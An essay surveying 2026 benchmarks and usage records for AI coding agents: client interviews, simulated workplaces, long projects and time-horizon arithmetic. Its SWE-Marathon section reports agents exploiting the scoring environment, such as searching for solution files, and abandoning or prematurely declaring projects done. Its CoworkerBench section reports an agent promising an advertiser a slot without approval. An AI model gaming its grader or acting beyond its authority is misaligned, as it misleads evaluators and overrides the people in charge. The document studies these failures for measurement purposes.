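*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on projects that start from a client's request. Its 100 tasks are built from Upwork jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent interviews a simulated client, with no limit on length, and then writes the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, with 67% of its projects passing every test.

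Agents ended these interviews too early, having obtained full information on an average of only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on the model. They seldom misunderstood what they did learn. When Li and colleagues later questioned them about fully disclosed requirements, 3–6% of the answers were wrong. Two cheaper models did much worse when they could keep asking questions while coding. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models confused outdated assumptions with the current requirements, which would fit the forgotten requirements in SWE-INTERACT.

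The table compares the conditions for several models. The first three rows count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Experiment | Model | Full information | Details missing, nobody to ask | Details missing, simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, software tasks | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Pu and colleagues, software tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
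| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 5% or less, by design | 9% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | Not tested | 27% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 49% |

Missing information lowers success in every experiment, by 17 to about 70 points depending on what the researchers removed. About a third of the omissions in Pu and colleagues' software tasks were harmless, because the researchers deliberately removed some details that agents could infer. The 6% in the last row, by contrast, is probably too low, because the tests call the finished program in a particular way and an agent that can't ask the client has to guess parts of that interface.

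Opus 4.8's fall from 51% to 27% gives a rough idea of how much this could shorten a time horizon. The fall lowers the log-odds of success by about 1.04. If the invented agent with a slope of 0.6 and a 256-minute horizon lost that much at every task length, its horizon would shrink by a factor of 2^(1.04/0.6), or about 3.3, to 77 minutes. The loss could well be larger on long tasks, which have more requirements to forget, but none of these experiments breaks the effect down by task length.

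These studies also don't report how human developers do with the same vague requests. A person would need longer too, which would raise the task's human time. Some of the agent's failures would then reflect a task that had become harder for everyone.

All of these simulated users reveal a goal that was fixed from the start. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) comes closer to simulating a real change of plan. Its simulated user adds to, revises or retracts a request while the agent is carrying it out, but the tasks involve using websites, not writing software.

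### Simulated workplaces

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) tests agents on 175 tasks in a simulated small software company. The agent can use the company's code repositories, project planner, shared files and chat, where language models play its colleagues. Evaluation scripts give partial credit for reaching checkpoints. The colleagues mostly serve as sources of information. *WorkWorlds* (2026) adds that each task creates or resets its own environment and that the company has no operating history, so how an agent treats a colleague in one task doesn't affect the next.

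Newer agents still have difficulty with parts of this benchmark. Pu and colleagues picked 13 of its file-handling tasks on which models could reach at least half of the checkpoints. With full instructions, five models from the GPT-5.2 generation completed 54–69% of them in at least one of three attempts. They completed 29–34% of the altered versions with missing details, and letting them ask questions added only 4 to 7 percentage points.

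*CoworkerBench* (2026), by Barres, Mekala and colleagues, is the most demanding test of an agent as a colleague. The agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, among colleagues who have their own goals and authority and can pressure it, withhold information or refuse requests. The technical work is deliberately easy. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who has to move a show. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the schedule correctly, but in two of three runs it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. A software developer makes the same kind of mistake by promising a customer a release date without the authority to do so.

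Astra, the best agent, handled 84% of the workdays correctly at least once in three runs, but only 50% in all three. On average, agents passed 93% of the technical checks and 61% of the checks on confidentiality and fairness. With more reasoning, agents failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something they should have held back from only 10% less often.

People found the tasks hard too. Fifty-four professionals worked through some of the same days, and the average agent beat them by 26 points on technical checks and 21 points on most organizational ones. There was no clear difference on confidentiality and fairness. The comparison is unfair to the professionals, who were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed, but it does show that a person wouldn't necessarily succeed where an agent fails on such tasks. Barres and colleagues also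 kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so an ordinary workday would probably produce higher scores.

### From a vague wish to an agreed specification

Suppose the sales manager at the invoicing company writes, "Please sort out the rounding, customers are complaining." An invoice lists three items at €1.12 each, with 20% tax. If the software rounds the tax on each item, it charges 3 × €0.22 = €0.66. If it rounds only the total, it charges €0.67. One accountant prefers the first rule because customers can check each line, and the other prefers the second because it matches her tax return. The developer has to turn the manager's message into a rule that everyone accepts.

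| Step | At the invoicing company | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice what is missing | The message doesn't identify the wrong amounts | Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Trinh and colleagues, Pu and colleagues |
| Find out who decides | The manager sent the request, but tax rules are the accountants' job | Barres and colleagues, mostly outside software |
| Ask for facts | Which countries do the customers live in? | Li and colleagues, Raghavendra and colleagues |
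| Uncover a conflict | The accountants want different rules | Trinh and colleagues, with one correct answer fixed in advance |
| Explain what each option costs | A separate setting for each customer takes a week and complicates later tax changes | None of these |
| Reach an agreement | One accountant gives up her rule in return for a new report | Only negotiations between models |
| Confirm the result | Both accountants approve a written rule | Li and colleagues question the agent about the requirements, but no client approves them |
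| Handle a change of mind | A large customer objects a week later | *When Users Change Their Mind*, on websites |

The tests mostly cover steps in which someone already has the answer. Li and colleagues' simulated client has a complete list of requirements, and where the real client changed course, the list contains only the final version. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) includes conflicting instructions from up to ten users, but the agent can resolve them by following a given order of authority. At the invoicing company, there is no existing answer to find, since the accountants' preferences may change once they hear that supporting both rules would take a week.

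There is much less research on such trade-offs. In *QUARE* (2026), language models that each represent a quality of the software negotiate requirements with one another. This can reveal conflicts, but no stakeholder has to accept the result. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) asked models to reallocate a company's resources after hearing from four advisers who disagreed. The more deeply the models engaged with the conflicting views, the more hedged and moderate their decisions became. This tendency could be harmful in software, since a compromise between two rounding rules might produce invoices that are wrong for both accountants.

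*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) had a language model read interview transcripts from industry and list the needs that stakeholders had implied but not stated. Domain experts thought 75% of these would be useful. Because the interviews had already taken place, this doesn't show whether the model would have asked the right questions.

### How simulated users differ from people

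Most simulated users answer immediately, have a clear goal, and have no stake in the outcome. Two studies used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, to compare simulated users with real people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 tasks with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details early and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed their approach, while people complained. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. Stronger models weren't reliably more realistic as users.

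In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users overstated an agent's success with real people on some tasks and understated it on others. They chose 18 shopping tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the average was 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45%. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with 39% of people. On tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded with 31%. The second gap is probably exaggerated, because five failures in a row are partly bad luck and the agent would have done better on another five runs. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) than with speakers of Standard American English (51%), a difference that tests with a single simulated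 user would not show. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's score by up to nine points.

Returning a pair of shoes is much simpler than specifying software, so these figures may not carry over to coding. The closest check for coding is *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which built simulated users from recordings of real coding sessions. Across 89 sessions, its simulator's replies resembled the real users' replies more closely than other simulators' replies did. Sixteen people also replayed their own sessions with different agents, and 14 of them changed their ranking of the agents. Such simulators can help people choose an agent, but even if their replies resemble those of real users, agents may not succeed at the same rate with both.

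Tasks built from recordings also cover only some of the work. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) could turn only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks. It had to reject sessions whose main result depended on things a test environment can't easily reproduce, such as a live service or private credentials.

Simulated users could make agents look better or worse at software work than real users would. A patient client who always has the answer makes the job easier. But Trinh and colleagues' simulated human replies "irrelevant question" to anything that misses a registered blocker, whereas a real accountant might guess what the developer needs from a clumsy question and mention the tax return unprompted. Even the colleagues in CoworkerBench, who have conflicting interests, may be more patient than real ones, as Barres and colleagues acknowledge, and they exist for only one day.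 None of these experiments gave agents the same vague software requests with both simulated and real clients, which would be necessary to measure the error.

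## Long projects, software design and tasks that need judgement

In those experiments, neither the simulated client nor the agent's software is used after the task ends. Real developers keep changing the same software for years, and each change depends on how they organized the code and data earlier (the software's architecture). Tests of the first version can't distinguish a good architecture from a bad one, because both do everything the client has asked for so far and the difference appears only when the client asks for something else.

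### An early choice that becomes expensive

Suppose the invoicing company starts its software from scratch and gives the job to two agents. All goods carry 20% tax at first. Agent A stores only the total of each invoice, such as €120, and writes the tax rate into the three programs that print, email and report invoices. Each program works backwards from the total (€120 / 1.2 = €100, so the tax is €20). Agent B stores the price and the tax rate of every line on the invoice. Both versions pass all the tests. Then two more requirements arrive, with these invented working times:

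| Requirement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 20% tax | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| The rate rises to 21% in January, but old invoices must still print as issued | 3 hours to add a date check to three programs | 0.5 hours to enter the new rate |
| Books carry only 5% tax | 20 hours to redesign the storage, convert old invoices and rewrite three programs | 1 hour to enter a second rate |
| Total | 25 hours | 5.5 hours |

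The books create a lot of work for agent A because an invoice's total no longer determines its tax. An invoice for €226 could contain €100 of books and €100 of stationery, with €26 of tax, or only stationery, with €39.22 of tax.

A benchmark that stopped after the first requirement would give both agents full marks, and if it also counted time, it would rank agent A higher. After the second requirement, the two would be close, at 5 and 4.5 hours. Agent A's choice would have been better if the company had abandoned the software after a month, because it would have saved the company two hours. Good design is partly guessing which changes are likely, so a test of design needs changes that the agent didn't know about when it started.

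### Agents that inherit their own code

Some newer benchmarks make agents build on their own earlier work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes results from two of them. ChainSWE arranges 304 issues from 54 projects into 100 chains of about three bugs each. The agent starts work on each bug either from code with correct fixes for the earlier ones or from the code its own repairs produced. SWE-Milestone has 98 development milestones from seven repositories. Agents attempt them either separately, from clean copies of the project, or one after another in a codebase that keeps all their changes.

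| Benchmark | Starting from correct code | Starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| ChainSWE, average success per bug | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| SWE-Milestone | About 80% or higher | 38% for the best agent |

On scikit-learn, one agent's SWE-Milestone score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that another benchmark, SWE-EVO, bases its 48 tasks on release notes. A whole release is harder to plan than a single bug fix. But the agent is changing a project that other people designed, so the tasks are a weaker test of how well the agent's own designs hold up.

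ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone detect decaying code only once it causes a failure. Agent A's invoicing software would score as well as agent B's if agent A eventually finished its 20 hours of rewriting. An evaluator could measure the decay more directly by tracking whether the time or text an agent needs for changes of similar size grows as the project ages.

Some of the decline in the table could come from ordinary failures adding up when later work needs earlier work to succeed. The large drops may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that agents damage their own projects.

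### What short tasks predict

If a task has ten independent steps and an agent completes each of them 95% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even if the tenth step is no harder than the first. Its score would therefore have to be below 60% to provide evidence that it has trouble with long tasks in particular.

Peng and colleagues propose making this comparison routine. An evaluator divides a long task into stages that each have a clear test. The same agent attempts each stage from a checkpoint, a prepared starting point where the earlier stages are already complete. If q₁ is its success rate on the first stage, q₂ on the second and so on, the prediction for the whole task is:

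P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The evaluator then lets the agent attempt the whole task without any resets and compares the two success rates:

Γ = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

Peng and colleagues call Γ the horizon residual. It is zero if the agent does as well as its results on the short stages predict, and positive if it does worse. If the agent with a 95% success rate on each of ten steps completes the whole task 30% of the time instead of the predicted 60%, Γ is ln(0.60 / 0.30), or about 0.69.

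Even a gap this large could be due to chance. Suppose the evaluator ran each stage 20 times and the whole task 20 times. Peng and colleagues' approximate formula for the uncertainty then gives a 95% interval for Γ of about −0.05 to 1.43, which includes zero. With 100 runs of the whole task, the interval narrows to between 0.25 and 1.13, so the agent does seem to do worse than predicted. Long runs are expensive, and few evaluators can afford 100 for each task.

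The evaluator also has to multiply the step success rates within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent never fails a step on half of the tasks and completes each step 90% of the time on the other half. If every task has ten steps, the agent should complete 67% of the tasks (the average of 100% and 35%). Someone who instead raised the average step success rate, 95%, to the tenth power would expect 60%, and would wrongly conclude that the agent handles long tasks unusually well.

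A positive residual doesn't show what caused it. The agent may have damaged the code or lost sight of the goal, or the growing transcript may have distracted the model. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and others that kept the history the same length and changed only the number of errors in it. Models were more accurate when the history contained fewer errors, so their accuracy depends on the content of earlier work as well as its amount. A residual can also be negative, because an agent working on the whole project may find and fix an earlier mistake.

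Evaluators can calculate the residual stage by stage, but a problem may appear long after the decision that caused it. In the invoicing example, agent A would fall behind most clearly at the third requirement, although it made the design choice that caused this at the first. If the checkpoint for the third requirement provides code that stores every line of an invoice, it replaces agent A's design with a better one. The comparison can then show how much agent A's design held it back, but only if the checkpoint gives the agent no other advantages, such as a clearer description of the next step.

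### The inherited-code results again

The same arithmetic makes the two benchmarks' results harder to interpret. Suppose an agent working through a chain of three bugs fixes each one 58.9% of the time when it starts from correct code, and a later fix can work only if all the earlier ones did. It would fix the first bug 59% of the time, the second 35% and the third 20%, for an average of 38%. ChainSWE's actual figure was 36.5%. Ordinary failures could therefore explain anywhere from none of the drop, if the bugs are independent, to nearly all of it, if they depend on one another this strictly.

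Most bugs in a project probably aren't linked that tightly, so the agent's own edits likely cause at least some of the drop by damaging the code. In support of this, 318 of 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same systems could fix when they started from correct code. The other 345 were on bugs they couldn't fix even then.

SWE-Milestone has 14 milestones per repository on average. If its scores represent the share of milestones completed, an agent with an 80% success rate on separate milestones would average only 27% on a strict chain of 14, where each milestone depends on the one before. The best agent scored 38%, so the fall from 80% isn't enough to show that its code decayed. The scikit-learn result is harder to explain this way, because a 93.2% success rate would give 61% on the same chain, far above the actual 21.1%. But the score could still be that low if the agent nearly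 always failed one early milestone that blocked the rest. Peng and colleagues also warn that combining the separate scores requires accounting for how the milestones depend on one another.

The best evidence about design would come from cases where the agent's earlier changes all passed their tests but a later change failed, even though the agent could make that later change in a well-designed version of the project. The averages mix these cases with failures caused by simple bugs the agent left behind. They still show that an agent's score on separate issues poorly predicts how well it will maintain a project alone, where both kinds of failure matter.

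### Software projects of several weeks

SWE-Marathon uses much longer individual tasks. It gives agents 20 projects, each of which Desai and colleagues estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The agents have two to ten hours of real time.

| Type of project | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a library or tool | 8 | Write a C compiler in the language Rust and match an existing compiler on 896 tests |
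| Copying a product | 5 | Build a team chat service that survives crashes |
| Machine learning | 5 | Rewrite a robot-control model and make it faster |
| Optimization | 2 | Arrange instructions for an unusual processor so that a program runs in under 1,250 cycles |

Desai and colleagues let the agent use some tests while it works and keep stricter ones hidden for the final score. For four of the product copies, a second AI agent also clicks through the interface, and the project gets the lower of the two scores. This covers some of what earlier suites left out, since a working service with an unusable interface now fails.

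Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted each of 20 projects five times, for 1,300 runs. None succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. Because each combination had only 100 runs on so few projects, a score of 30% has a standard error of between 5 and 10 percentage points. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results are from mid-2026 and probably understate what GPT-6 Astra and later models can do.

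These scores fit METR's fast-growing horizons quite well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, an agent with that horizon should complete 26% of 40-hour tasks and 5% of 400-hour tasks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete 50% and 12%, respectively. A total below 30% is therefore about as expected for projects of this length, although the comparison is rough because the task writers also estimated the human times.

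Agents often failed because they checked their own work poorly, declared a project infeasible or stopped before they had finished, rather than because any particular piece of code was difficult. In 13.8% of runs, they tried to exploit the environment or the scoring program, for example by looking for a solution file. Desai and colleagues had anticipated this and used a "cheating" agent to find loopholes in candidate tasks before accepting them. A developer who stopped halfway through a three-week project and announced that it was complete would cause more trouble than one who asked for another week, but a pass rate doesn't distinguish between them.

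Pass rates also become less informative as tasks get longer, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, found in a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents. An agent that completes nine tenths of a project gets the same zero as one that does nothing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, therefore give partial credit. Their 46 tasks include software engineering, scientific data work and games, and each consists of several subtasks with their own scores. The overall score is the weighted average of these:

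R = (w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here r is the score on a subtask, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. A task counts as solved if R is at least 0.95.

Grok 4.5, the best of 17 models, solved 28.3% of the tasks by that standard and 19.6% perfectly, with an average score of 0.51. Across all models, 6.4% of runs solved the task, 31% made almost no progress and 63% fell in between. Kimi K2.6 solved none of the tasks but came close on five, which an ordinary pass rate would not show.

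Partial credit is better for tracking progress than for deciding what an agent can do alone. Invoicing software that scores 94% might give a developer a good start, but it might also charge every foreign customer the wrong tax. The low pass rates also partly reflect how the researchers built the benchmark. They adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro to complete within 90 minutes, and they gave every agent the same limit. The average run lasted 88.9 minutes, so many agents probably ran out of time, and a longer limit might have raised their scores.

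### METR's longer tasks

METR's own suite has also included much longer tasks since the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Citing coverage by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

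If a work week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the model's 80% horizon would be about eight hours at a slope of 0.6.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. At that rate, it would rise from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in a little over seven months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had expected the climb from o1's level to a working month to take almost five years, and forecasters who followed the trend closely also expected slower growth. In January 2026, Cotra saw only a one-in-five chance that the longest horizon at the end of the year would exceed about 40 hours. METR has changed its tasks since then, so part of the difference may come from that change.

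The exact length is much less certain than the direction. If METR's human times are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

An error that affects only the longest tasks would also distort the trend. If METR overestimated how long those tasks take humans by a factor of two, the true horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40. The latest models would then be one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress, behind the published trend. That would weaken the claim that growth has recently sped up.

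A horizon of 40 hours also exceeds the 30-hour limit of the earlier data. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may rise at a different rate beyond that limit, and their warning now applies to the leading models. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem in the full title of their update, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### What length adds by itself

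An agent that works for a week without help has to organize a large program, keep to its plan and find its own mistakes before they spread, abilities that an afternoon's work hardly tests. A long task therefore tests some design skill even if the instructions never change. For example, an agent that rewrites a large system in another language will struggle with the last module if it organized the first one badly.

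But design is much easier when the instructions are complete from the start. If agent A had known that the tax rate would change and that books would have their own rate, it would have had an obvious reason to store every line. Thirteen of SWE-Marathon's 20 projects rebuild a library or copy a product, so much of what the agent has to achieve is settled before it starts. The results are good evidence about similar work that companies do, such as moving old systems to new languages, but weaker evidence about building a new product whose users don't yet know what they want.

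Two tasks that each take a person a week count as equally long when measured by time horizon, but they could also differ greatly in how much their stages depend on each other. Peng and colleagues suggest reporting both the number of stages in a task and the length of the longest chain in which each stage depends on the one before. Renaming a hundred separate items is a lot of work, but almost none of the renames depend on each other. Changing how a company stores its invoices, and then every program that reads them, may take only four stages, but a mistake in the first affects all the others.

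Chen and colleagues also point out that a task can need many steps without requiring the agent to remember anything from one session to the next. The developer at the invoicing company may return to the tax code in a year and remember why she rejected a simpler design. An agent that finishes a week's work in one session doesn't need to remember such reasons later, but an agent that maintained the software would, unless someone wrote them down for it.

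Horizons can also grow a lot without any new ability to manage long projects. If every step has the same chance of success and the agent can't recover from mistakes, an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps falls below a 50% chance of finishing at 14 steps. At 99%, this happens at 69 steps. A modest improvement in per-step reliability therefore lets the agent complete tasks about five times as long at the same success rate. The improvement would also help on real projects, but it doesn't mean the agent has become better at anticipating a client's next request.

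### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also includes tasks that are difficult because they require judgement. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. In another, the models score philosophical arguments. Both are meant to represent the judgement needed in AI research, where someone has to decide which question is worth studying before anyone can write code to answer it.

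Evaluation design is an example of work that automatic tests can't grade well. A model could turn the invoicing company's 40 old bugs into tasks with clear instructions and flawless tests, in a program that runs perfectly. But if the company wanted to know whether an agent could handle its accountants, the evaluation would measure the wrong thing, and a reviewer would have to notice that.

Models fell short of human performance on the philosophical arguments. The reports on evaluation design are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Faisal's article reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy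 work.

The first two statements could both be true if METR's bar is lower than what its staff would want to use. Faisal's version conflicts with the rating for Opus 5.5, unless "borderline" is too uncertain to count as clearing the bar. The rating is more specific than either general statement, so the best reading is that the newest models were close to METR's bar and had improved noticeably within a year. A borderline rating is weak support for letting a model design evaluations without a researcher to check them, though it doesn't show that models can't do this work at all.

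These ratings can't be placed on the time-horizon chart because the distance from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into doublings of task length, and the next step up might be easier or much harder. Reviewers may also become stricter as they see more AI-written designs and start to recognize the same weaknesses, unless they score old and new designs together without knowing which model wrote them.

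Tasks that need judgement can be short. A person may take half an hour to read an argument and decide whether it works, which is far below the time horizon of a model that can do a week of programming. If models still do worse than people on this task, human completion time alone is a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for models. METR would not detect this weakness by adding longer programming tasks.

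The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz, a researcher on the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

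## Records of agents used in real software and research work

Records of everyday use avoid the problem of choosing tasks, because the tasks are whatever people hand to agents. But these records lack most of what makes benchmark results comparable, since the mix of tasks changes from month to month, nobody times a person on the same task, and people step in whenever they like. The most detailed records come from AI companies studying their own staff.

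### OpenAI's data on its own researchers

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes how the company's research organization uses coding agents. In the post, "researcher" means anyone in that organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the data cover a good deal of ordinary software work.

OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether a coding agent succeeded at what a researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated human time and counted only those whose outcome the classifier could establish. It left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In its post, OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks had uncertain outcomes or how often the classifier agreed with the researchers.

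Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished tasks without any intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
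|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Counting only unassisted successes lowers the success rate considerably. If people still intervened in half of the successful longer tasks in October, the agents' success rate with help would be about 70%, twice the 35% in the table. This may be why OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", even though the same agents failed to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

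Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August 1 and October 18 agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users).

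If the two kinds of task were equally long, that difference would correspond to a 16-fold gap in time horizon, using the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples. A single horizon for "research work at OpenAI" would therefore hide differences about as large as those between some benchmarks.

Agents can be useful even if they fail half the time, because a researcher may lose only the time needed to notice a failed attempt. For more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged at least four. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In interviews, researchers still criticized the agents' research judgement.

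### From success rates to a time horizon

The two rows of the table are enough for a rough horizon. The middle of each band on a logarithmic scale is about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, so the bands are one doubling apart. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 in the shorter band and −0.62 in the longer one, which gives a slope of 0.46. Extending that line in both directions, and doing the same for March, gives these horizons:

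| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Someone who looked only at 80% success would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

The 80% horizon is much less reliable, because it requires extending the line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and if it had been 38%, under seven minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between about 2 and 2.3 hours either way. A classifier that makes a few more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones could easily produce an error of three percentage points.

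Errors in the estimated human times also tend to flatten the curve. Some tasks in the two-to-four-hour band would really take a person a day, and some in the next band would take an hour, so the two bands' success rates look closer than they should. A steeper line, with a slope of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon, would put the 80% horizon at 27 minutes instead of 16.

### How users' choices affect success rates

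People delegate the work they expect an agent to manage, so agents don't get a random sample of people's work. People also ask for more as agents improve. Suppose the invoicing company's developers delegate 80 small jobs and 20 large ones in January, and the agent completes 60% of the small jobs and 20% of the large ones. In October, because the agent has improved, they delegate 30 small jobs and 70 large ones, and it completes 80% of the small jobs and 40% of the large ones. The overall success rate is 52% in both months, even though the agent has become much better at both kinds of job.

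Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an automated pipeline to analyse usage of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. From the start to the middle of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one request for more than eight hours of work rose almost tenfold. These hours are the pipeline's estimate of how long the request would take an experienced person. The study doesn't show that agents completed those requests, and users may submit huge tasks simply to see what happens.

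OpenAI's division into time bands removes much of this problem, but people can also choose harder tasks of the same length. A developer who used to delegate three-hour formatting jobs may now delegate three-hour bugs with no known cause. If so, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

Researchers can also learn what agents are good at and give them more of that work, which would make the rise in success rates overstate the agents' improvement. In September, OpenAI reported that the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help had grown notably since January. At the success rates for monitoring and serving code, an even split between the two would give an average of 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of tasks, the average would rise to about 66% without any change in the agents. OpenAI acknowledged that the changing mix of tasks may explain part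 of the improvement. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

The same uncertainty affects the shape of the curve. Developers may do simple ten-minute jobs themselves, because explaining them would take almost as long, and delegate mainly the puzzling ones. They may delegate a week's work only when it is unusually repetitive. The short tasks in the records would then be harder than average and the long ones easier, which would make the 80% horizon look too short.

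Some work hardly appears in these records. In September, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of it. A success rate for tasks that researchers delegate therefore measures little of the planning they keep for themselves.

Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes leaves another gap in the records. Suppose the classifier can establish the outcome of 60 tasks out of 100, and 46% of those, or about 28, succeeded. The success rate for all 100 tasks could be from 28% to 68%. The uncertain tasks probably include many that required judgement, since it may take months to find out whether an experiment was worth running. Records of real use can therefore over-represent work that is easy to check, much as automatically graded benchmarks do.

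Records of finished work have a different bias because they leave out failures. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex's public code repository and asked language models to estimate how long each merged pull request (an accepted change) would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed included work estimated at more than 24 hours in total, up from 2% a year earlier.

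Agents probably helped produce much of that work, and the project accepted it, which is a higher standard than passing tests. But a day with 30 hours' worth of accepted work might contain ten unrelated three-hour changes, so it doesn't imply that agents have a 30-hour time horizon. Epoch also treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or worked differently.

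### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In November, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, used the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. His argument is about how long a task agents can complete with 80% reliability. He had already made a sceptical case about AI that speeds up its own development in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026).

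Naam compares the 80% horizon inside each company with the one METR's measure would predict for the same model. He gets the prediction by converting the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, to a horizon on METR's scale. The predicted horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times the internal one at Google.

A second comparison in the same article lets us calculate the horizons behind these ratios. Naam's reconstruction puts the 80% horizon of the leading models on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of the internal horizon at OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. His estimates are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If he used the same estimates for the ratios of 33 and 41, the predictions for the companies' own models were about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

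The 12-minute figure for OpenAI is close to the 16 minutes that follow from the two October success rates, so Naam's reading of the internal data is reasonable. But the comparison also depends on how closely its two sides match.

Naam notes the objection that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. The conversion could add error, especially for models beyond the range where METR has good data, but the result agrees fairly well with METR's newer tasks. GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon on those tasks implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 40 times Naam's 12 minutes. Using this figure instead of the index would slightly widen the gap. The work-week figure is also uncertain, but the gap would still be large if that figure were off by a factor of two or three.

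**Different models.** Researchers may use several models in the same month, including older and cheaper ones. If the average session used a model two months behind the one in the comparison, and horizons double every four months, this would explain a factor of about 1.4. The problem is more serious for the larger ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the leading models with records from particular companies and so also include any lag between those companies and the leader.

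Naam also records the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. In Epoch's tests on its own work, Claude Fable 5.2 had a clear lead, which gives this objection some support. But Anthropic's lead can't explain Naam's ratio of 33, because that ratio compares predictions for OpenAI's models with OpenAI's records.

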